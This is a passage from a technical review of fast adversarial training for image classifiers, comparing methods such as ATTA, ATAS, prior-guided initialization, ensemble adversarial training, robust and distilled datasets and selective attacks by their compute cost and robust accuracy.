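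The clearest failure is on PathMNIST. Its images are even smaller than those of CIFAR-10 and it has only nine classes, yet N-FGSM and AAER, both stable on CIFAR-10, kept less than 2% robust accuracy. *SORA* attributes the difficulty to finer textures, classes that lie closer together and uneven class sizes. A single-step method that is stable on CIFAR-10 may therefore need to be checked against a multi-step attack, and possibly retuned, on every new dataset.

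## Reusing perturbations from earlier epochs

PGD training discards each perturbation after one weight update and starts the attack from a new random point when the same image comes up in the next epoch. A network changes little in one epoch, so the old perturbation would usually still be effective, and one attack step starting from it can be as effective as several from a random point. The compute multiplier stays at 1.7, as in other single-step training, but the program has to store a perturbation for every training image.

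### How long an attack keeps working

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network also fools another. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested this between epochs of the same training run. They made adversarial examples against the network from one, two and three epochs earlier and tested them on the later network. The ratio between the two networks' error rates was above 0.93, and so was the ratio between their losses. Examples made against networks trained in the same way from other random seeds transferred less well.

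They then took one attack step per epoch and carried the perturbation forward to the next. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, the perturbation raised the loss as much as a 12-step PGD attack started from scratch. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched 35 steps of PGD.

### ATTA step by step

Zheng and colleagues built a training method on this result and called it ATTA. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows.

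1. Pad every image with a border four pixels wide, and add a small random perturbation to the padded image.
2. When the image comes up, choose a random crop and possibly a mirror flip, and apply them to both the clean image and the stored perturbed copy.
3. Take K attack steps from the perturbed crop, keeping every value within ε of the clean crop.
4. Update the weights on the attacked crop.
5. Undo the flip and the crop, and write the new perturbation back to its place in the padded image.
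6. Every ten epochs, replace all the stored perturbations with new random ones.

With K = 1, the step size is about 4/255. Suppose the radius is 8/255, a colour value is 120 out of 255, and its random start is 121. If the gradient is positive in the first two epochs, the value rises to 125 and then to 128, the maximum the radius allows. If the gradient turns negative in the third epoch, the value falls to 124.

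The fifth step keeps perturbations aligned with the images. If the crop starts two pixels from the left edge in one epoch and six pixels in the next, a perturbation reused without correction lands four pixels away from the features it was made for. ATTA with one attack step reached 50.96% accuracy under PGD-20 with the correction and 42.55% without it. Turning off cropping and flipping gave only 41.64%, because the network then trained on less varied images.

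The perturbations are reset because the weights change so quickly at the start of training that early perturbations are useless a few epochs later. Zheng and colleagues never reset them on MNIST, where they used no augmentation.

They also changed the TRADES attack, which pushes the model's output away from its prediction on the clean input. That prediction changes from epoch to epoch, so a stored perturbation would have been computed against an outdated one. Attacking the correct label instead raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.08% to 54.50%.

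### ATTA against PGD

Zheng and colleagues trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.18% | 22.3% | 435 |
| PGD-10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 |
| ATTA, 3 steps | 85.44% | 52.56% | 267 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 |
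| TRADES with PGD-10 | 84.13% | 56.6% | 2,028 |
| TRADES with ATTA, 3 steps | 84.23% | 56.36% | 320 |

ATTA with one attack step was 15 times as fast as PGD-10 and more robust, but taking fewer attack steps accounts for only a factor of 4.7, the speedup of PGD-1 over PGD-10. That factor is close to the 4.6 expected from operation counts of 23 for PGD-10 and 5 for PGD-1. PGD-1 took 3.2 times as long as ATTA, although both use one attack step per update. This difference probably comes mostly from a longer training schedule, because the ATTA networks trained for 40 epochs while the PGD networks used the settings recommended for the original method.

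ATTA's lead in robustness also shrinks against stronger attacks. Under PGD-100, the accuracy of one-step ATTA fell to 48.18%, compared with 46.77% for PGD-10 training. The shorter schedule may have helped ATTA here too, by limiting robust overfitting.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) reran the comparison with AutoAttack in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, and the order reversed. On a 28-layer Wide ResNet, ATTA reached 46.84% robust accuracy after 1.70 hours of training, and PGD-10 reached 51.27% after 8.49 hours. Reuse made training five times as fast but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

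Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, developed nearly the same method from a different observation. They found that iterative attacks gain little after about five steps, and that the intermediate perturbations fool the network often enough to be worth training on. Their method therefore spreads one iterative attack over several epochs, taking one step in each, and then restarts from the clean image.

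On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used steps of half the radius and reset the perturbations every ten epochs. A perturbation can then reach the full radius in two epochs, so the network trains against strong attacks for most of the cycle. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 43.78%, compared with 46.74% for seven-step PGD training, and clean accuracy was 3.9 points lower. Training took 7.4 hours instead of about 31. They tested only FGSM and PGD-type attacks, so the true gap in robustness could be larger.

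### A step size for each image

Huang and colleagues' method, ATAS, adds an adaptive step size to ATTA. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the average length of their gradients and trained networks on different parts of the ranking with random-start FGSM. No network collapsed at a step size of 10/255, but as they increased it, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first.

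ATAS therefore takes short steps on those images and long steps on the others. For each image, it keeps a running average *v* of the squared length of the gradient and sets the step to

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v}}$$

On CIFAR-10, *c* is 0.01 and γ/*c* is 16/255. An image whose gradient is close to zero gets a step of 16/255, an image with √*v* = 0.01 gets 8/255, and one with √*v* = 0.03 gets 4/255. The attack already computes the gradient, so the adjustment needs no extra passes and stores only one number per image.

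Short steps work badly with a random start because a single short step cannot move the perturbation far from where it began. Starting from the previous epoch's perturbation removes this limit because the steps add up over several epochs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, hours | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | ImageNet at 2/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 85.00% | 51.27% | 8.49 | 27.11% | not run |
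| ATAS | 85.96% | 48.72% | 1.63 | 25.03% | 46.01% |
| ATTA | 85.90% | 46.84% | 1.70 | 24.42% | 45.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 80.21% | 0.00% | 1.67 | 0.00% | 43.58% |
| Free | 84.54% | 41.19% | 2.31 | 19.60% | 40.80% |

The CIFAR networks are 28-layer Wide ResNets with a perturbation bound of 8/255, and the ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s. ATAS recovers about two of the 4.4 points that ATTA loses to PGD on CIFAR-10. On a ResNet-18, ATAS comes within 0.6 points of PGD-10, while ATTA does no better than a random start. Huang and colleagues did not have the compute to train a PGD network on ImageNet, so the ImageNet column compares reuse only with the other fast methods, which it beats.

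They also offer a proof that ATAS converges faster than ATTA. It assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the image, which does not hold for neural networks, and it analyses a variant in which the step size can never grow back. The result is also weaker than they claim. Dividing their main error term for ATTA by the one for ATAS gives

$$(1-\beta)^{1/4}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\text{mean of }G_i^2}}{\text{mean of }G_i}$$

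where *Gᵢ* bounds the gradient length for image *i*, and β = 0.5 controls the running average. Huang and colleagues write the first factor upside down, which makes the ratio always greater than 1. Written correctly, the factor is 0.84, so the bound favours ATAS only if the gradient lengths vary widely between images. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theory.

### Prior-guided starts

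*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses stored perturbations mainly to prevent catastrophic overfitting. In its experiments, catastrophic overfitting began around epoch 20 with plain FGSM training and around epoch 74 with random-start FGSM, but did not occur in 110 epochs of training with two PGD steps. Two-step PGD amounts to FGSM from a start that is already adversarial, and a stored perturbation provides such a start without the extra step.

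They tested three sources for the initial perturbation: the previous minibatch, the same image in the previous epoch, and a running sum of the signs of the image's gradients over all earlier epochs. The running sum multiplies the old total by 0.3 before adding each new sign, so recent epochs count most.

They also added a penalty to the loss, equal to ten times the squared distance between the network's outputs for the starting perturbation and the finished one. Computing the penalty raised training time on CIFAR-10 from 51 to 73 minutes. The table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack of the best ResNet-18 from each run.

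| Start of the attack | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% | 46.80% |
| Previous minibatch | 43.30% | 47.47% |
| Previous epoch | 43.39% | 47.94% |
| Running sum over epochs | 43.99% | 49.00% |

PGD training reached 48.68% in 265 minutes, so the best prior-guided method matched it in 28% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which alone prevented the collapse even with random starts. With the penalty, using the running sum gave 2.2 points more than a random start and 1.5 more than using the previous minibatch, an option that needs no storage per image.

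Jia and colleagues use a theorem to argue that a prior-guided start converges faster than a random one. The theorem assumes that the finished perturbation lies within a Euclidean distance ε of the start. But a sign step changes every pixel value, so on a CIFAR image a step of only ε/10 per value can cover a Euclidean distance of 5.5ε. The assumption therefore rules out most of the steps the method takes.

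### The price of storage

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Storing its perturbation at 32 bits per value takes 0.6 megabytes, usually much more than the compressed photograph takes.

| Dataset | One perturbation per image, 32-bit |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.9 GB |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels | 770 GB |

ATTA's padding increases the memory needed for CIFAR-10 to nearly 1 GB. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, a 2023 follow-up to the prior-guided method, uses extra memory to obtain a starting perturbation without additional gradient computation.

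Measured memory use can be several times the size of one perturbation per image. Pan and Yao recorded peak GPU memory on Tiny-ImageNet in a benchmark that includes FGSM-PGI, the prior-guided method, but not ATTA or ATAS.

| Method | AutoAttack | Seconds | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.87% | 8,109 | 4.56 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | 18.90% | 10,994 | 4.58 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.57 GB |
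| LIET | 19.88% | 11,463 | 4.61 GB |

FGSM-PGI needs 14 GB more memory than plain FGSM, nearly three times the 4.9 GB needed to store one perturbation per image. The running-sum version stores two arrays, the sum and the next starting point, which together take 9.8 GB. The penalty probably accounts for some of the rest, because the program has to hold activations for two sets of images.

FGSM-UAP avoids almost all of this storage by starting from a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes the network misclassify many different images. One pattern for Tiny-ImageNet takes about 50 kilobytes. FGSM-UAP was 0.65 points less robust than FGSM-PGI on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.45 points less on both CIFAR datasets, so the 14 GB added very little robustness. Pan and Yao also helped design FGSM-UAP, but another pair of methods in the benchmark gave a similar result. FGSM-MEP-CS, which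 stores gradient history, used 21.21 GB and reached 18.23% robust accuracy, while its random-start counterpart FGSM-RS-CS used 6.64 GB and reached 18.74%.

The perturbations can be stored off the GPU, but at 770 GB they don't fit in the main memory of most machines either. Huang and colleagues found that reading and writing them on disk slowed training significantly. They instead shrank each ImageNet perturbation from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it again before the next attack, which reduced the total to about 16 GB. Shrinking the perturbations removes fine detail, but ATTA and ATAS still beat random-start FGSM on ImageNet by 1.4 and 2.4 points. Storing each value in one byte instead of four would lose less detail, but the perturbations would still take up 193 GB.

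### When a stored attack goes stale

A stored perturbation is useful only if the network has not changed much since the attack that produced it. Large learning rates change the weights more between visits to an image, so reuse should help least early in training and in short schedules that keep the learning rate high. Resetting the stored perturbations limits the harm from outdated ones, but after each reset the attack has to build up again.

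Strong data augmentation causes a different mismatch between the stored perturbation and the image. Flips and simple crops are easy to undo, but the random crops usually used on ImageNet also change the scale, so the program has to resample the perturbation, which blurs it. Methods that blend two images are worse because the perturbation also depends on the second image, which will probably be different in the next epoch.

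Very large datasets make both the storage and the staleness worse. For a billion images at 224 × 224 pixels, the perturbations would take about 600 terabytes. In batches of 4,096, about 244,000 weight updates would pass between uses of the same image, compared with 391 for CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. If training makes only one pass through the data, no image is repeated and the stored perturbations are useless.

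Training at that scale can reuse only what carries over from one image to another, such as a universal pattern, the previous minibatch's perturbation or the single running step size in *SORA*. Some methods for language models similarly keep a pool of attack prompts between updates.

On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues used only the previous-minibatch start because the other two needed too much memory. At 4/255, a ResNet-50 reached 34.93% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 32.66% for random-start FGSM, but training took 63.7 hours instead of 44.5. At 8/255, it reached 14.33%, while the random-start network's accuracy fell to zero. They did not train an ImageNet network with the penalty and a random start, so the penalty may account for most of these gains, as it did on CIFAR-10.

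## Training on attacks computed in advance from other models

Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, researchers can compute perturbations once on other, fixed networks, store them, and reuse them in any number of training runs. Each run then needs little more compute than standard training, whereas methods that reuse a network's own earlier perturbations still take at least one attack step per image in every epoch. The drawback is that stored attacks do not change as the network learns. Researchers first tried the idea on ImageNet, mainly to fix a fault in single-step training.

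### One-step training on ImageNet and label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended adversarial training to ImageNet. Earlier work had used only small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, on 50 machines, replacing 16 of the 32 images in each minibatch with adversarial examples computed from the current weights. Computing these examples takes one forward and one backward pass on half the images, which adds about a third to the compute of a standard training step.

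Their attack was a variant of FGSM. Plain FGSM raises the loss for the correct label, while theirs lowers the loss for the label that the network considers least likely, *y*ₗₗ:

$$\delta=-\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

They drew a random radius of up to 16/255 for each image, because networks trained at a single radius were robust only at that radius.

They avoided plain FGSM because of an effect they called label leaking. A network trained and tested on FGSM examples had 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% on images attacked at 8/255. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. If the perturbations for pandas tend to resemble one another, for example, the network can learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the panda. The effect disappeared when the attack did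 not use the correct label. With the least-likely-label attack, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied.

Avoiding label leaking did not make the network robust. At a perturbation size of 16/255, it had 73.9% accuracy under the one-step attack it trained on, compared with 29.5% for an undefended network. Under the iterative version of that attack, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of compute and did not make the network robust.

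"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" measured how often perturbations that fooled one Inception v3 also fooled another trained from a different random start. The rate was 56% for FGSM, 46% for iterated FGSM and 13% for the iterated least-likely-label attack. The attacks that the paper's adversarially trained network could not resist transferred least often, so the paper still predicts some protection against attackers who don't have the network's weights and must compute perturbations on a network of their own.

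### Why the network seemed robust

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this network was much less robust than it appeared, even to one-step attacks. At a radius of 16/256, its accuracy was 73.4% under an attack computed with its own weights (a white-box attack), but 63.7% under the same attack computed on Inception v4. Knowing the weights should make an attack stronger, so the network's gradients had become misleading.

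One-step adversarial training had curved the loss sharply around each image, much as in catastrophic overfitting, so a single gradient step found only a weak perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss after a one-step attack was 19% of the loss after an iterative attack for a standard Inception v3, and 7% for the adversarially trained one. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks, lowering the accuracy of an undefended Inception v4 to 68.9%, compared with 60.8% for perturbations from a standard Inception v3.

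The one-step attack escaped the curved region when it started from a random point, and it reduced the trained network's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%. A two-step iterative attack reduced accuracy less.

### Ensemble adversarial training

A network cannot weaken attacks computed on a different network. Ensemble adversarial training therefore trains on a mix of perturbations computed on the network in training and on fixed, previously trained networks.

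1. Choose a source network at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed ones.
2. Use it to compute one-step least-likely-label perturbations for half of the minibatch.
3. Train on the attacked half and the clean half together.

Tramèr and colleagues trained one version of Inception v3 on attacks from two fixed models, a standard Inception v3 and a 50-layer residual network. For a second version, they added attacks from Inception ResNet v2, a larger classifier. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2 on attacks from two fixed models.

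The gradients of the fixed networks can be computed once for the whole training set. With two fixed sources, only one minibatch in three then needs attack passes, which reduces the cost multiplier from about 1.33 to 1.11. Storage is manageable, since the gradient signs for ImageNet at 224 pixels take about 24 GB per source at one bit per value. However, random cropping misaligns the stored signs with the images, as it does any stored perturbation.

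Tramèr and colleagues computed all the gradients during training instead of storing them in advance, and halved the minibatch so that every network fitted in memory. Their Inception v3 needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 for the version of Kurakin and colleagues, and they attribute the difference to harder examples and smaller minibatches. Even with stored gradients, 280 epochs at a multiplier of 1.11 would have taken about 25% more compute than 187 epochs at 1.33. The larger Inception ResNet v2 needed only 175 epochs, compared with about 160 for its baseline.

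They tested the networks at 16/256 with attacks transferred from Inception v4 and two residual networks, none of which had been used in training. The last column of the table gives accuracy under the most damaging of 20 transferred attacks.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | One-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
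| Inception v3, one-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed sources | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed sources | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed sources | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training added about seven points of accuracy under transferred attacks for each architecture. A third fixed source added only 0.6 points more and lowered accuracy under the white-box attack by 13 points, because the network then trained on its own perturbations less often.

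The method failed against iterative white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report error rates similar to those of the one-step network, which had almost no accuracy under the strongest iterative attack.

The defence did much better in a 2017 competition, where attackers submitted perturbed images without access to the defending networks. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first round, averaging 95.3% accuracy on images chosen to be easy. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, so attackers could use its weights in the later rounds. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. Another defence, which randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network, had the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%.

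The assumption that iterative attacks transfer badly has also become less reliable since 2017, because researchers have designed iterative attacks to transfer. One 2021 method, for example, adds momentum and averages out variation in the gradient.

### What a fixed set of attacks protects against

A fixed set of attacks stops revealing weaknesses once the network has learned to resist it. PGD training keeps searching for new weaknesses in the current weights, but stored perturbations can only test for old ones. Tramèr and colleagues give a theoretical version of this limit. If a network resists the attacks in its training set, its error on a future attack is bounded, provided that attack is not much stronger on average than those in the set. An iterative attack that uses the network's own weights is much stronger, so the theorem gives no guarantee against it.

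Iterative attacks take the most compute, so computing them in advance would save the most, but they transferred least between models in tests by Kurakin and colleagues. Stored iterative attacks may therefore be easier examples for a new network than stored one-step attacks.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why only some perturbations transfer. Some perturbations change patterns in the image that predict the label, and any network trained on the same data tends to learn those patterns. Others exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights, which the paper calls an adversarial bug. To tell them apart, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output.

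On standard CIFAR-10 networks, many of the successful attacks at small radii were bugs, while most at larger radii changed the shared patterns. In a separate test at 16/255, ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time after the usual random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. Under the same changes, examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct label 86% of the time.

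On this account, training on perturbations from other networks can make a network resist attacks on the shared patterns, but those perturbations do not exploit the network's own bugs. This fits the results of ensemble training, which helped against transferred attacks from unfamiliar architectures but failed against iterative attacks on the network itself.

The limit is not absolute, because training on other networks' attacks also changed how the network responded to attacks computed from itself. The ratio of its loss under one-step attacks to its loss under iterative attacks rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed source networks and to 18% with three, close to the 19% of a standard network. Its gradients had become informative again, but it was still not robust. Developers who train language models on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model break its rules, face a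 similar limit.

### Robust datasets

Another way to prepare attacks in advance is to rewrite the training images so that standard training on them produces a robust network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, did this for CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, looked for a new image that produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer:

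$$\min_{x'}\ \|g(x')-g(x)\|_2$$

Here *g* gives the activations. The search starts from an unrelated image or noise, and the resulting image gets the label of *x*. Since the robust network responds mainly to patterns that small perturbations cannot change, that image should contain mostly those patterns.

They tested the networks against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.25 or 0.5.

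| Training | Clean accuracy | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

Standard training on the rewritten images gave a network real robustness without any attack during training, but its accuracy at the larger perturbation size was less than half that of the adversarially trained network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested at 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. PGD training usually reaches only 45% to 50% at that radius, so their attack was probably weak and the true robust accuracy of the network trained on rewritten images is probably below 2.0%. They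 report that the rewritten images still contain fragile patterns, and they attribute the gap to these patterns.

The dataset also takes a lot of compute to make. Someone has to train the robust network first, and then each step of the image search takes a forward and a backward pass. If the search took 1,000 steps per image, making the dataset would use as much compute as 667 epochs of standard training. Training the robust network with 100 epochs of PGD-7 brings the total to about 1,240 epochs. Each later 100-epoch run on the dataset would save about 470 epochs compared with PGD-7, so the third run would recover the compute spent. Compared with single-step training, recovering it would take 18 runs, and the networks trained on the dataset would be much less robust.

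### Distilled robust datasets

Dataset distillation replaces a training set with a few synthetic images per class, so that training takes very little compute. Several recent methods are also designed to make models trained on the small set robust.

Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, first train a network adversarially on the full dataset and save its weights θ after every epoch. A second network starts from the saved weights at epoch *t* and trains for *N* steps on the synthetic images, reaching weights θ′. The program then adjusts the images to minimize

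$$\frac{\|\theta'_{t+N}-\theta_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta_{t+M}-\theta_t\|^2}$$

so that a short run on the synthetic images moves the weights as *M* epochs of adversarial training did. This didn't work at first, because the weights change too abruptly during adversarial training. With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 was 4.80%, slightly below the 5.55% of a method with no adversarial training. Saving a running average of the weights instead raised it to 11.85%.

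Robust accuracy fell from 14.33% with one synthetic image per class to 10.72% with 50, while clean accuracy rose from 35.96% to 62.86%. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes the same pattern in a robustness benchmark, where networks trained on very small distilled sets can be more robust than networks trained on the original data, but the advantage shrinks with more images. Robustness also depends on the architecture. Images distilled with a small convolutional network gave a ResNet-18 only 7.06% robust accuracy, half of what they gave the small network.

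In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose C²R, which concentrates on the images closest to being misclassified and pushes the classes further apart. They report that it beats earlier robust distillation by 2.8 points on average, but their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class are less encouraging. The table includes ROME, an earlier robust method, and D⁴M, which uses a generative model to make typical images of each class and has no step aimed at robustness.

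| Method | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D⁴M | 69.81% | 43.00% | 21.77% | 9.45% | 3.50% |
| ROME | 60.21% | 38.73% | 18.99% | 8.29% | 3.10% |
| C²R | 64.73% | 40.67% | 22.49% | 8.67% | 3.56% |

C²R is about as robust as D⁴M and five points less accurate on clean images. It has a clear advantage only with very few images per class. With one image per class, its accuracy at a radius of 2/255 is 21.20%, compared with 7.88% for D⁴M, but its clean accuracy is only 35.04%. At the usual radius of 8/255, C²R with 50 images per class has 2.58% accuracy under PGD.

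These methods still have to run attacks to generate the data. Li and colleagues reduce that compute by storing each image's last perturbation and reusing it if it still works. Otherwise, they compute one new gradient and try two or three step lengths using only forward passes. This made distillation 1.4 times as fast as with multi-step PGD and lowered robust accuracy by about 0.2 points.

Training on the finished distilled set takes little compute. Lai and colleagues trained for 500 epochs on 500 images, which processes as many images as five epochs on CIFAR-10. The single-step method of Wong and colleagues needed no prepared data and reached 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 in about 15 epochs, which take as much compute as 25 epochs of standard training. Training on the distilled set therefore uses about a fifth of the compute per run, not counting the work of making the set, but the resulting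 network has almost no robustness at that radius.

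## Attacking only a selected part of the data

Distilled datasets save compute by replacing the training images. Other methods keep the real images but spend less compute on some of them. Some drop images from training, some train on every image but attack only a subset, and others vary the number of attack steps per image. The savings from attacking fewer images are easy to overstate, because the weight update still takes the same compute.

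### How much a partial attack can save

A PGD-K training step takes 2K forward passes' worth of compute for the attack and 3 for the weight update. If the program attacks a fraction ρ of the batch and trains on the remaining images unmodified, the cost multiplier becomes

$$\frac{2K\rho+3}{3}$$

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the multiplier falls from 7.7 to 3.0. This is a 2.6-fold saving, less than 1/ρ ≈ 3.3.

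| What the program does with each batch, K = 10 | Forward passes | Cost multiplier | Saving over PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks every image | 23 | 7.7 | none |
| Attacks 30%, trains on the rest clean | 9 | 3.0 | 2.6 times |
| Takes ten steps on 30%, two on 50% and none on 20% | 11 | 3.7 | 2.1 times |
| Drops 70%, attacks the rest | 6.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 times |

Training speeds up by the full factor of 1/ρ, where ρ is the fraction of images kept, only if the other images are dropped from training entirely. With ρ = 0.3 and a fixed batch size, dropping them also removes 70% of the weight updates, and training on all the images for 30% as many epochs would save just as much computation. A pruning method therefore has to beat a shorter schedule on all the images as well as full-length training.

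Choosing the images also takes compute. If the program needs a separate forward pass to rank the batch, the partial attack takes 10 passes instead of 9, and the saving falls to a factor of 2.3. Elapsed time may fall by even less because of the GPU's fixed overhead, which cancelled the whole saving for the selective method that Zhan and colleagues timed.

### Attacking part of each batch

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each batch with PGD-10 and claim that this cuts the computation by a factor of about 1/ρ, or 4. The formula above gives 2.9. Their loss also adds a term for the attacked images to the clean loss for the whole batch, which brings a training step to 8.75 forward passes and lowers the saving to a factor of 2.6. On CIFAR-10, they measured 198.53 minutes for the selective method and 255.62 for full PGD training,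 a reduction by a factor of 1.29, which they describe as nearly twofold.

They tested two ways of choosing the images. The first uses the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The program draws images with a probability inversely proportional to the size of the margin, so it mostly picks images near the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The second favours images whose weight gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient of the batch. This requires a separate weight gradient for every image, which ordinary training doesn't compute.

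| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Full PGD-10 training | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| Attack 25%, chosen by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| Attack 25%, chosen by gradient | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| Attack 25%, chosen at random | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| Standard training | 89.27% | 11.55% |

Selecting data by margin gave 10 points more robustness than selecting it at random, so the selection rule matters. The comparison with full PGD training is less convincing. Standard training normally gives no robustness at 8/255, so its score of 11.55% here suggests that the test attack was weak. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but report results only for PGD-40.

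*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) splits the data in a similar way. It runs a simple attack on the whole training set, then uses adversarial training on the images that prove vulnerable and ordinary training on the rest. If the simple attack is FGSM, each round of filtering takes about as much compute as an epoch of standard training, with two passes for the attack and one to check the result.

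### A different number of steps for each image

*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the images in each batch into three groups: outliers, which the network gets wrong even without an attack; boundary images, which it gets right until an attack changes its answer; and robust images, which it gets right even under attack.

An experiment on MNIST set the number of attack steps to zero for one of three groups of images (boundary, outlier or robust) and varied it for the other two. The baseline, PGD-7 training on every image, gave 90.6% robust accuracy. Without attacks on the boundary images, no setting exceeded 40%. The best setting without attacks on the outliers was one point better than the baseline, and the best without attacks on the robust images was 1.4 points worse.

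That test used a ten-step attack to sort the images, which would defeat the purpose in real training. BulletTrain sorts them from the clean outputs instead:

1. Run the clean images through the network. Any image it misclassifies is an outlier.
2. For each of the others, compute the variance of the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. A high variance means that one class dominates and the image is probably far from the boundary.
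3. Estimate the share of robust images from the network's accuracy on recent attacked batches, reduced by a fifth to be cautious.
4. Label that share of the batch, starting from the highest variance, as robust and the remaining images as boundary.
5. Take ten attack steps on boundary images, two on robust images and none on outliers.

On CIFAR-10, boundary images made up 28% of the data on average, robust images 54% and outliers 18%, which gave an average of 3.9 attack steps per image. Sorting the images adds almost no computation because TRADES already computes the clean outputs. By the operation count for TRADES, a training step falls from 27 forward passes to about 15, a 1.8-fold speedup. Hua and colleagues measured a 2.2-fold speedup, which reduces their 44.78-hour TRADES run to about 20 hours. The measured speedup may exceed the estimate because the attack program computed unneeded weight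 gradients.

The 34-layer Wide ResNet lost almost no robustness with BulletTrain. Its accuracy under PGD-100 with ten restarts was 54.32%, compared with 54.33% without BulletTrain, and its clean accuracy was 1 point higher. Results were similar under attacks with 1,000 steps. Hua and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or try choosing the boundary images at random.

The BulletTrain paper also compares its method with giving every image fewer attack steps, a good control because the compute is the same. Two steps on every image gave 50.56% accuracy under PGD-20. Three steps on boundary images, two on robust images and none on outliers (misclassified images) gave 55.93% in the same time. Both settings average about two steps per image, and most images get nearly the same treatment in each. The advantage may therefore come more from leaving misclassified images unattacked than from concentrating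 on the boundary.

*Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* (VDAT; Feng, Fan and Sun, 2025) also ranks images by their distance from the decision boundary and filters out those that are far from it. Feng, Fan and Sun report that VDAT is up to 76% more efficient than the best fast adversarial training methods (not PGD), with higher clean and robust accuracy, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

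Single-step training takes as much computation per image as five forward passes, three of which go to the weight update. Skipping the attack on every image would therefore save only 40%, so a 76% reduction in time must come partly from something else, such as dropping images from training or comparing against one of the slower fast methods. The choice of baseline alone can make that much difference. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, random-start FGSM took 77% less time than GradAlign on Tiny-ImageNet, with no data selection.

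### Dropping images altogether

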